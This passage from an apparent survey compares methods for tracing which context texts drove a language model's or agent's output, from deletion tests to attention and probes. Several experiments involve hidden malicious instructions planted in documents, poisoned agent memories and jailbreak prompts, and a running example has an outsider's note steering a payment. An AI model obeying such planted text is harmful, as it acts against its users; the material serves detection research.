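The paper tested faithfulness on models that wrote biographies from lists of facts. It re-ran each model with only the selected facts, then with only the others, and measured how much better the first run preserved the original output sentence. On Llama-3.1-8B, with preservation measured by logical entailment, the paper's method scored 0.108, LIME scored 0.131, and matching words between the facts and the output scored 0.060. With preservation measured by text similarity, word matching scored 0.240 and the paper's method only 0.023. Copying facts into a biography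 favours word matching, but these results are still weak evidence for using the method on agents. The interpreter also learns which sentences tend to occur together, which doesn't establish that the closed model used them.

### Passages and messages

Larger units keep related sentences together. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to answer questions about long documents and cite their evidence. They divided the documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Because larger blocks contain more text, they compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text.

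Citation quality was highest with blocks of four to eight sentences in 12 of 16 comparisons, and with larger blocks in the other four. When Llama-3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, its score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. The best block size also depended on the task. In one range of citation lengths, it was four sentences for questions that combined separate facts and 16 for summaries of government reports.

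Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, which counts a block as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant. But Wang and colleagues also measured whether all the cited text together supported the statement, which does not favour large blocks in the same way. In the range they examined most closely, this measure also peaked at eight-sentence blocks for the two largest models.

The models wrote these citations themselves. The scores measure whether the cited text supports a statement, not whether it influenced the model. The researchers also did not measure how long people take to check a citation. While annotating a sample, they often had to read beyond blocks of one or two sentences, and in blocks of 16 or more sentences they had to search for the relevant part.

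Using messages as the units of an agent's history takes the least compute, and each message has a recorded role. However, a message can be a one-word confirmation or a 30-page document, and it can contain text by several people. If the lookup result for Alice includes both her genuine account number and an outsider's note, a high score for the message can't show which of them affected the payment.

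### Fields and concepts

In many applications, software fills in a template, and its fields make convenient units. Captum, Meta's open-source explanation library, lets users define units in this way. Miglani and colleagues use the sentence "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user proceeds in four steps:

1. Mark the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as units.
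2. Give each a replacement, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" or "Seattle" for "Palm Coast", or a list of replacements to sample from.
3. Group units that belong together, such as the city and state. Otherwise the test may include "Seattle, FL".
4. Choose an output to explain, such as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", and a scoring method.

With Shapley values, the city, Palm Coast, scored 1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. These scores are relative to the replacement cities, so they might be quite different if the replacements were all golf resorts. Five fields take few model calls to score and are easy to understand. But the fixed words of the template receive no score, so this approach cannot show that a standing instruction caused an action. Someone must also define the fields in advance, which is difficult for free text that arrives during a run.

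*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, a method that chooses its units automatically. These units, called "concepts", are single words with substantial meaning. ConceptX tags each word's part of speech, keeps candidates such as nouns and verbs, and ranks them by their number of links in ConceptNet, a large database of related ideas. It then samples combinations of concepts to keep, and removes the remaining concepts or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. Words that aren't concepts stay in place. A concept's score is the average similarity between the new responses and a target when the concept is present, minus the average when it is absent. The target can be the original response or an idea such as "harmful".

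Amara and colleagues added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to instructions that tend to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of cases, compared with under 10% for TokenSHAP, which scores every token. In another test, they deleted the top-ranked word from prompts designed to make Mistral-7B give harmful answers. The attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 24% with ConceptX and to 31% with TokenSHAP. It is hard to tell how much of ConceptX's advantage comes from better scoring and how much from never choosing words like "the". Deleting random content words would have been a useful comparison.

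Ignoring small words can also be a serious mistake. TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX on Gemma-3-4B when the task was to find the word that determines a film review's sentiment. Amara and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on words such as "not" and "without". An agent's rules contain many such words. For example, "refunds do not need approval" and "refunds need approval" contain the same concepts but have opposite meanings. ConceptX also leaves out numbers, because it keeps only certain word classes, so it would not score a refund limit or an account number.

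### Token-level detail or whole propositions

Rezaee and colleagues argue that words are ambiguous outside a proposition, so the sentence is the smallest sensible unit. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that sentences are too coarse, because people often want the source of one number, year or name. In its example, a model recommends a medicine based on both migraine frequency and liver toxicity, but a single source sentence may support only one of these points.

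TokenShapley stores each token of the source text together with a vector representing the words before it. For a token in the response, it finds the places in the source where the preceding words are most similar and checks whether the same token follows. It then calculates Shapley values for this lookup. The values therefore measure how well the source predicts the token by matching, not how the language model would respond if the source were missing.

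On the QuoteSum benchmark, TokenShapley with Llama-3 found the right source for marked words in 92.5% of cases, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the model's internal representations. It did less well on a test in which Xiao and colleagues deleted the selected sentences and measured the drop in the response's log-probability. The drop was 1.01 with TokenShapley and 1.38 with ContextCite, a sentence-level method that learns from random deletions and directly targets this measure.

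The two positions can be combined. The case for tokens is strongest for the output, where a user may care about a single value, and the case for propositions for the input, where deleting a token can destroy the meaning. Even QuoteSum combines the two, marking individual words in the answer but labeling the passage each came from. Someone investigating the payment to Alice can likewise explain just the account number in the transfer, using whole sentences or records as the input units.

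### Criteria for choosing a unit

A good unit can be removed without making the remaining text incoherent. Removing only the lookup result leaves a tool call without a result, so it is better to remove the call too or to substitute another plausible result. A unit should also make sense by itself, which is a reason to keep "this limit does not apply to refunds" with the sentence that states the limit.

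Each unit should come from one source wherever possible. For example, an outsider's note inside a bank record should be a separate unit from the account number, because the investigator may need to check who had the authority to write each of them. If deleting a single field would make the record invalid, it is usually better to replace the field's value.

The unit of text should fit the reader's question. A fraud investigator asking where the value 5521 came from needs individual fields, while a compliance officer asking which rule allowed the payment needs policy clauses. Someone deciding whether to delete a document needs a score for the whole document.

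These criteria will often leave more than one reasonable way to divide the text. The investigator can then calculate the scores under two divisions and publish both. If policy A scores 1/2 under one and 1/3 under the other, readers will know not to attach much meaning to either number.

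## Experiments that delete parts of the context

Deletion experiments test whether an output depends on a piece of text. They can't show why the model used the text or whether it should have.

Researchers have mostly run these experiments on models that answer a single question from a set of documents. Histories with many turns raise further problems, but the basic procedure is the same.

### ContextCite

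Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask in *ContextCite* which parts of the context caused a model to make a statement. These can differ from the parts that support the statement. If a model misreads a date, the sentence it misread caused its answer, even though nothing in the documents supports that answer.

Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into d units, usually sentences.
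2. Toss a fair coin for each unit and delete the ones that come up tails. Repeat this to get n shortened contexts.
3. For each shortened context, compute the probability p that the model would produce its original response. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. Convert each p into log-odds, y = log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts y from which units were present. The weight wᵢ is the score of unit i.

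The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvⱼᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where vⱼᵢ is 1 if unit i was present in context j and 0 if not. The second term sets most weights to exactly zero. This makes it possible to estimate many weights from few measurements, provided that only a few units matter. In one example with 98 sentences, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and 32 deletions were enough. In theory the number needed grows only as k log d, where k is the number of units that matter.

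ContextCite therefore takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The calls can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests of accuracy. The **top-k log-probability drop** is

log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without the k highest-scoring units)

where R is the response and C the context. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the drop is 4.6. A larger drop means that the method found more important units.

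The **linear datamodeling score** checks the rest of the ranking. The investigator draws new random deletions and, for each one, adds up the scores of the units that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response after each deletion. A value of 1 means the sums put all the deletions in the same order as the actual probabilities.

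With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on question answering and news summaries. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later measured linear datamodeling scores of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite on the same three datasets, using Llama-3-8B. These scores are high, but the test favours ContextCite because it uses random deletions, and ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions too.

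Random deletion also copes with some redundancy. In the refund example, where leave-one-out misses both policies, coin tosses remove the two together a quarter of the time, so each gets a weight of half the full effect, before any shrinkage by LASSO. With m interchangeable copies, each copy's weight is only 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ of the full effect. For five copies that is 1/16, and all five are removed together in only one of every 32 draws on average. In about 36% of runs of 32 draws, the five are never removed together, so the results give no evidence that any copy matters.

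Cohen-Wang and colleagues list repeated information as a likely cause of failure and suggest checking the linear model on a few extra deletions. That check would often miss the five copies too, because so few deletions will rarely remove all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also warn about statements that follow from earlier ones. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the age, because the birth year is already in the response.

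### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) combine four shortcuts to approximate leave-one-out with less computation. They tested these mainly on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Shortcut | Speed-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the stored computation for text before the deleted unit | 2 in theory, 1.6 in practice | Almost identical scores |
| Score paragraphs, then only the sentences in the best ones | Up to the number of sentences per paragraph | Paragraph scores correlated 0.97 with summed sentence scores |
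| Use a smaller proxy model from the same family | About 9 with 8 billion parameters, 70 with 1 billion | Scores correlated 0.94 and 0.88 with the large model's |
| Discard text with a proxy, then score the rest with the large model | Up to the ratio of the models' sizes | An 8-billion-parameter proxy kept 85% of the standout units in its top ten |

Combined, the shortcuts can be more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out, which makes explaining a response about 30 times faster than generating it. At a 300-fold speed-up, agreement with human annotations of the important sentences was only 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out scores.

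Like leave-one-out, the shortcuts also miss the influence of duplicated information. The high correlation between paragraph and sentence scores suggests that duplicates within a paragraph were rare in the test questions, but they may be common in an agent's history. Proxies from a different model family did somewhat worse, which matters for closed models whose developers publish no smaller version.

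### Searching a long context

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the K most important texts without scoring every text separately. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in half. It repeats this until each group contains a single text. With 200 texts, K = 5 and Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders, this takes up to about 1,200 calls, compared with 4,000 for scoring every text separately.

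TracLLM also changes the scores by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, because a text such as "Bob is taller than Charlie" may contribute nothing until "Alice is taller than Bob" is present. It then takes the highest score from three methods. These changes help find important texts, but unlike Shapley values, the resulting scores don't add up to the total effect.

To test it, the researchers hid a malicious instruction five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words. They divided the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to find the five passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. Precision is the share of those passages that contained part of the instruction.

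| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| Each passage by itself | 0.94 | 4 |

Leave-one-out failed because removing one copy of the instruction left four others. In the last row, giving the model one passage at a time worked as well as TracLLM with about 1% of the computation. But this method relies on each passage being enough to produce the output by itself. In another test, one planted passage gave Bob's favourite phrase and a second told the model to output it. Scoring passages one at a time found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

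Wang, Zou and colleagues also tried TracLLM on a healthcare agent that read 50 stored memories, three of them malicious. It found at least 98% of the malicious memories for each of five attacks. They prove that the search finds every text responsible for an output if any one of them is enough to cause it or if all of them are needed. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a large enough K, and it does not cover mixtures of the two cases, such as a refund that requires either policy A or both B and C.

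### Texts that work in combination

Scoring each text separately can't show that an effect comes from two texts in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the combination of the two words.

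Testing every combination is rarely possible. Among 100 units there are about 79 million groups of five or fewer. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups usually matter. It writes the model's output under deletion as

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)ᵐ·ᵏ F(k)

Here m records which units are present, and each k stands for one group of units. The term for a group changes sign whenever one of its units is added or removed, and F(k) is the size of that term. SPEX chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The sign changes show which units belong to each important group. Investigators can convert the results into Shapley values or the interaction terms m(S).

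SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, but it needs roughly 20,000 model calls for 100 units. In one question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold. It builds on the observation that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the results of random deletions and reads the interactions from the fitted trees. Across four datasets, it predicted the effects of new deletions about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model like ContextCite's. It also kept improving with more deletions after the linear model had stopped.

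Interactions can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards this answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the deletions show only that the combination of words mattered.

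The evidence for these methods is also narrow. SPEX was tested on three datasets and ProxySPEX on four, and none of them contained an agent's run. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue that researchers should test interpretation methods on at least dozens of varied tasks, and they use SPEX as an example of a method that struggles to meet some of their standards. Yu helped develop both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

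### Removing tools

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, removes tools instead of text. The agent answers a request with all its tools, then again with various subsets of them. The value of a subset S is the similarity between the two answers:

v(S) = similarity(answer with S, answer with all tools)

AgentSHAP removes each tool by itself, samples further subsets of tools at random, and estimates Shapley values from the results. The agent writes a new response in each run, whereas ContextCite scores a fixed one. With eight tools and the default settings, AgentSHAP takes about 130 runs instead of the 256 needed for exact values. By default, it samples half of the remaining subsets, so 20 tools would require over 500,000 runs unless the user samples a much smaller share.

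Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on simple requests involving arithmetic, share prices and encyclopedia searches:

- **Consistency:** scores from repeated runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.945 (1 would mean identical proportions). This test used nine requests and only three tools.
- **Removal:** taking away the highest-scoring tool reduced the answer's similarity to the original by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.
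- **Irrelevant tools:** after Horovicz added four unrelated tools, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the unrelated ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven requests.
- **Different subjects:** with six tools available, the expected tool ranked first in 86% of cases.

The removal test is partly circular, because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool by itself. In the other tests, a log of tool calls might have identified the expected tool just as well. AgentSHAP would be more useful where an agent calls several tools and only some affect its answer, but these tests don't cover such cases in detail.

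Horovicz acknowledges that the method does not measure how tools work together, how their importance changes during a conversation, or the effect of the order in which the agent calls them. The method also can't identify which part of a tool's output mattered. In the payment to Alice, removing the lookup tool would stop the transfer, so the tool would get a high score. Its score would also be high if it had returned an outsider's account number and the agent had paid that account.

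### Text the model already knows

A document may get a low score because it is irrelevant, or because the model learned the same information in training and can still use it after the document is deleted. Trinh and colleagues, at Aalto University, give the example of a programming manual that correctly states which version of a software library supports a command. Removing the manual may have little effect on a model that has already learned this.

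To control part of what the models knew, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Without any context, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each question comes with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents excluded from fine-tuning. GPT-4o helped select relevant passages and joined them into one text, marking the source of each.

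Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley using four metrics:

- The **base-model context attribution score** (BCS) tests whether the top k passages are both sufficient and necessary for the original model to answer correctly. Sufficiency is the share of the context's benefit that remains when the model sees only those passages. Necessity is the share that disappears when they are removed. BCS is the square root of the product of the two.
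- **Cross-model context attribution consistency** (CAC) measures how similar the ranking of passages is before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks.
- The **attribution preservation score** (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC.
- **Source separation precision** (SSP) is the share of passages for which the method correctly identifies whether the information was also in the fine-tuning data. The dataset contains equal numbers of both, so guessing would score 0.5.

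The results for Qwen3-32B, with the top three passages, were:

| Method | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

TracLLM's three passages were enough to recover the whole benefit of the context, but removing them lost only 44% of that benefit, so the other passages could often take their place. CAC ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all three models, so fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably even though the passages were the same. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also tended to fall after fine-tuning.

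For source separation, the researchers used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context and the original model could not. TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B had the best result, 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. None of the four methods produces source labels, so the researchers added rules to turn their scores into labels. Poor rules can't fully explain the result, because the raw scores on the two smaller models were also close to chance at every possible cut-off.

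Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods can't distinguish irrelevant text from text the model already knows. The researchers selected all six passages for relevance, so their experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that the scores don't reveal which passages came from the fine-tuning data. Some of the fine-tuning passages may have taught the model nothing, and the original models probably already knew some of the other material. The BCS figures for Llama-3-8B may also be unreliable. For three of the methods, every sufficiency and necessity value is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that they were calculated from very few questions.

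It is also debatable whether a change in ranking is a mistake. If a model has memorized a manual, its answer depends less on the copy in the prompt. A low score for that copy is correct for someone deciding whether to remove it, but misleading for an auditor looking for the document that supports the answer.

An agent's model can probably fill in deleted general rules and common programming commands from its training more often than deleted private details. It is unlikely to have learned Alice's account number in training, but may well have learned that shops often refund small purchases without approval. An investigator can check for this by changing the text instead of deleting it. If the agent approves an $80 refund when the policy's limit is $100 but refuses it when the limit is $50, the decision depends on the policy document, whatever the model learned in training.

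## Measurements taken inside the model

Deletion experiments require running the model again for each version of the history. Someone with access to the model's weights can instead examine the calculation that produced the original action, sometimes in less time than a single run takes. But a pattern inside a model may have no effect on what the model does, so researchers need to check these measurements against deletions or other interventions. Outsiders studying a closed model again need a proxy.

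### Gradients

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The gradient of an output score, such as the log-probability of a transfer, gives the rate at which the score changes with each of those numbers. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every token. An investigator can combine each token's gradients into a single score, for example by multiplying each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding the results.

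A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, but investigators usually want to know what the output would be without a piece of text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

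Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2, so the input's score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). Computing the scores takes 20 to 300 calls to the model.

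In the refund example, either of two policy documents, A or B, is enough. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for the two documents, and suppose the output follows the simplest smooth function that fits this case, F = a + b − ab. With both documents present, the gradients 1 − b and 1 − a are both 0, so plain gradients give each document a score of zero, as leave-one-out does. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along the path a = b = t, as t goes from 0 to 1. Each gradient on that path is 1 − t, which averages 1/2, so each document scores 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. A real network may behave much less smoothly, and its normal inputs never include half-present documents.

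Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but Sarpong and Commey point out that such proofs cover only a type of method chosen in advance. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to integrated gradients.

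### Why one action and not another

Someone who asks why the agent paid account 5521 may really want to know why it didn't pay Alice's old account, 3310. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens:

Δℓ = ℓ(chosen token) − ℓ(alternative token)

Here ℓ is the logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The user's request to pay Alice probably raises the scores of both accounts, so much of its effect cancels out. The remaining effect comes from text that favoured one account over the other. The comparison uses the first token where the two account numbers differ.

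*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mistakes that small open models made on four ordinary benchmarks. One of these, GAIA2, tests agents, and its inputs averaged over 12,000 tokens. For each failure, language models and human annotators identified the first wrong token. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have returned the model to a correct path.

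The researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% of the GAIA2 failures, about 20% of the failures in coding and instruction following, and 41% in mathematics. In most of the excluded GAIA2 cases, they could not find a valid alternative. The method is therefore hard to apply when an agent goes wrong gradually or when no single token change would have prevented the failure.

Tan and colleagues scored the input tokens with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. In one case, they asked a model for a travel itinerary without commas, and it wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against this choice. In a larger model from the same family, the word clearly counted against writing a comma.

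In most of the usable cases from GAIA2, coding and instruction following, the token scores were enough for the researchers to see what had gone wrong. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant text. The researchers could not explain many of the mathematical errors, even after tracing the scores through the model's layers. In one of these, a model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1.

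These judgements are partly subjective. Two annotators initially agreed in only 47% of cases on whether the scores explained a coding failure, and in 88% after they discussed the categories. A masking test on 60 failures gives firmer evidence. Tan and colleagues hid the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 hidden tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, and plain gradients also failed to fix a few cases. Without a comparison to hiding randomly chosen tokens, though, it is hard to tell how easily the wrong choices could be changed by any masking.

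Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the original relevance propagation method because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The masking results suggest that methods derived from it are still useful in practice.

### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many attention heads. For each token it processes, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the preceding text. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each place. Because the model already computes them, they are convenient candidate explanations.

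In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that they could often change the weights substantially without changing the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights helped predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation. More recently, researchers have mostly avoided this argument by testing whether attention can predict the effects of deleting text.

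Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn which heads are useful for this. Their method, AT2, scores unit i as

score(i) = Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ(i)

where Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to the unit while the model writes the output, and θₕ is how far to rely on that head. To learn the θ values, AT2 deletes random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and adjusts them until the scores predict the effects.

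AT2 is best thought of as a fast estimate of deletion effects. Training it takes about 64,000 model runs, but scoring a new response then takes less than half as long as one run. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per response, so AT2 requires less total computation after roughly 2,000 responses. AT2 matched ContextCite run with a substantial number of deletions, and did better than gradients or a plain average over all attention heads. It also worked for tracing an answer back to sentences in the model's own reasoning, which is useful for agents.

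Attention has its own problem with duplicated text. Because a head's weights add up to 1, five tokens that look identical to it can get at most 1/5 each. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, call this dispersion. Their method reduces it as follows:

1. Draw 40% of the texts in the context at random.
2. Run the model on these texts with the original output attached, and record the average attention from the output to each token.
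3. Score each text by the average of its five highest-scoring tokens, since most of the other tokens add noise.
4. Repeat this 30 times and average the scores, counting a text as zero whenever it was left out.

With five copies of an instruction, a draw contains two on average, so the attention is less thinly spread.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods in two tests. The first was the hidden-instruction test already described for TracLLM. In the second, five of 50 retrieved texts contained false information. Precision is again the share of planted texts among the five highest-scoring ones.

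| Method | Hidden instructions: precision | Seconds | False texts: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Each text by itself | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 9 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2, after training | 0.87 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

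AttnTrace was the most accurate in both tests and more than 15 times faster than TracLLM, the best deletion method. AT2 did worse than a plain average on the false texts, so its learned weights may not carry over to every task. When two planted texts worked only in combination, AttnTrace and TracLLM each found 98% of the planted texts that contained instructions.

For closed models, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B's attention as a proxy. When GPT-5 followed hidden instructions, the proxy found 92% of the planted passages. Removing the five highest-scoring passages reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. This is good causal evidence for these attacks. But hidden instructions stand out from the surrounding text, so the proxy might be worse at finding which of several ordinary policy clauses influenced GPT-5.

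### Concepts with names

Researchers also look for concepts in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, because a list of influential tokens doesn't show how the model represents them. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something like "this request concerns a payment" from a hidden state. Or they may train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

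Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that neither probes nor sparse autoencoders reliably show what information a model uses. A probe can accurately detect information that the model ignores. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and the paper cites evidence that random autoencoders can match trained ones on some tests.

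Their alternative is to build concepts into the model from the start. They labelled over a trillion tokens of text using about 33,000 concepts, and trained Steerling-8B to pass its predictions through a layer that represents them. Because the concepts' contributions simply add up, the score for an output token y splits exactly:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part of the score that the concepts don't account for. Suppose the score for "transfer" is 3.0, made up of 2.1 from "bank payments", 0.6 from "customer requests" and 0.3 left over. If the split is right, switching off "bank payments" should lower the score to 0.9.

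Madsen and colleagues require predictions like this to match the result of actually making the change, which they call agreement. At the concept layer, the match is exact by construction. They also require the change to be of a kind the model was trained on. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so an investigator can mask part of the input without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Masking avoids much of the difficulty of choosing replacement text.

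Even when the split is exact, its labels can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The calculation would correctly predict the effect of switching the concept off, but a reader would misunderstand why the output changed. The split also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed which concepts were present.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters. Interpretable models therefore seem practical to build, at least at this size, but they don't help explain an agent that runs on an ordinary model.

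### Finding the parts that matter

In ordinary models, researchers can test internal parts such as attention heads and neurons by swapping their activity between two runs, which is called an interchange intervention. Suppose one prompt gives Alice's account as 5521 and a second gives it as 7730. If copying one attention head's activity from the second run into the first makes the model write 7730, that head helps carry the account number. The method needs one run per part, and far more runs to test combinations of parts.

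In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead train a ranking of the parts. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-ranked parts as they were in the first run. It blends the others towards their activity in the second run, then adjusts the ranking to preserve the first run's answer. Because k keeps changing, the ranking gives sets that nest like Russian dolls, from the most important parts to the whole model.

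For the causal check, the researchers completely swap every part outside the top k and measure how much of the model's preference for the original answer survives. They repeat this for sets ranging from 0.1% of the parts to all of them, and average the results. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. A score of about 1 would mean that the sets preserved the full model's preference on average. The score of 5.6 therefore means that many of the sets produced a much stronger preference for the right answer than the full model did. On a second measure, which rewards small sets that still give the right answer, integrated gradients was sometimes slightly better.

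Arora and colleagues prove that their method's scores match a version of integrated gradients after one step of a simple form of training, though further training can make the scores differ. They also argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the method learns a ranking for a specific task instead of scores that must add up to a total.

The benchmark consists of short tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The method also learns one ranking for a whole set of examples, so it could identify the parts a model generally uses to copy account numbers but could not explain a single payment to Alice.

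### When an agent doesn't act on what it represents

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* compares an agent's internal information with its actions. The agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-20b. It moved through a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it saw the whole grid at every step. The researchers analysed 3,194 moves.

They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. Before any reasoning, the probes identified the state of the key and door perfectly in situations that they had not been trained on, and they placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. To estimate its preferences, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would best explain them. The belief-action gap is then

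R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

where g is the estimated value of the position a move leads to, a is the chosen move, and the averages E are over the agent's estimated beliefs. A gap of zero means that the agent chose the best move by its own estimated beliefs and preferences.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and it fell to 0.268 after reasoning. These gaps correspond to odds of about 1.6 to 1 and 1.3 to 1 in favour of the best move over the chosen one. As far as the probes could detect, the improvement did not come from clearer beliefs. After reasoning, the probes placed the agent within one cell only 60.8% of the time.

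The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. An agent that chooses partly at random would also normally show some gap.

More direct evidence shows that the agent doesn't always act on correct information. In three examples, it correctly answered that a direction was blocked but still walked into the wall. The researchers also tracked its preferred move by repeatedly making it choose before it had finished reasoning. It switched from a good move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it answered all six questions about its current situation correctly both before and after the switch.

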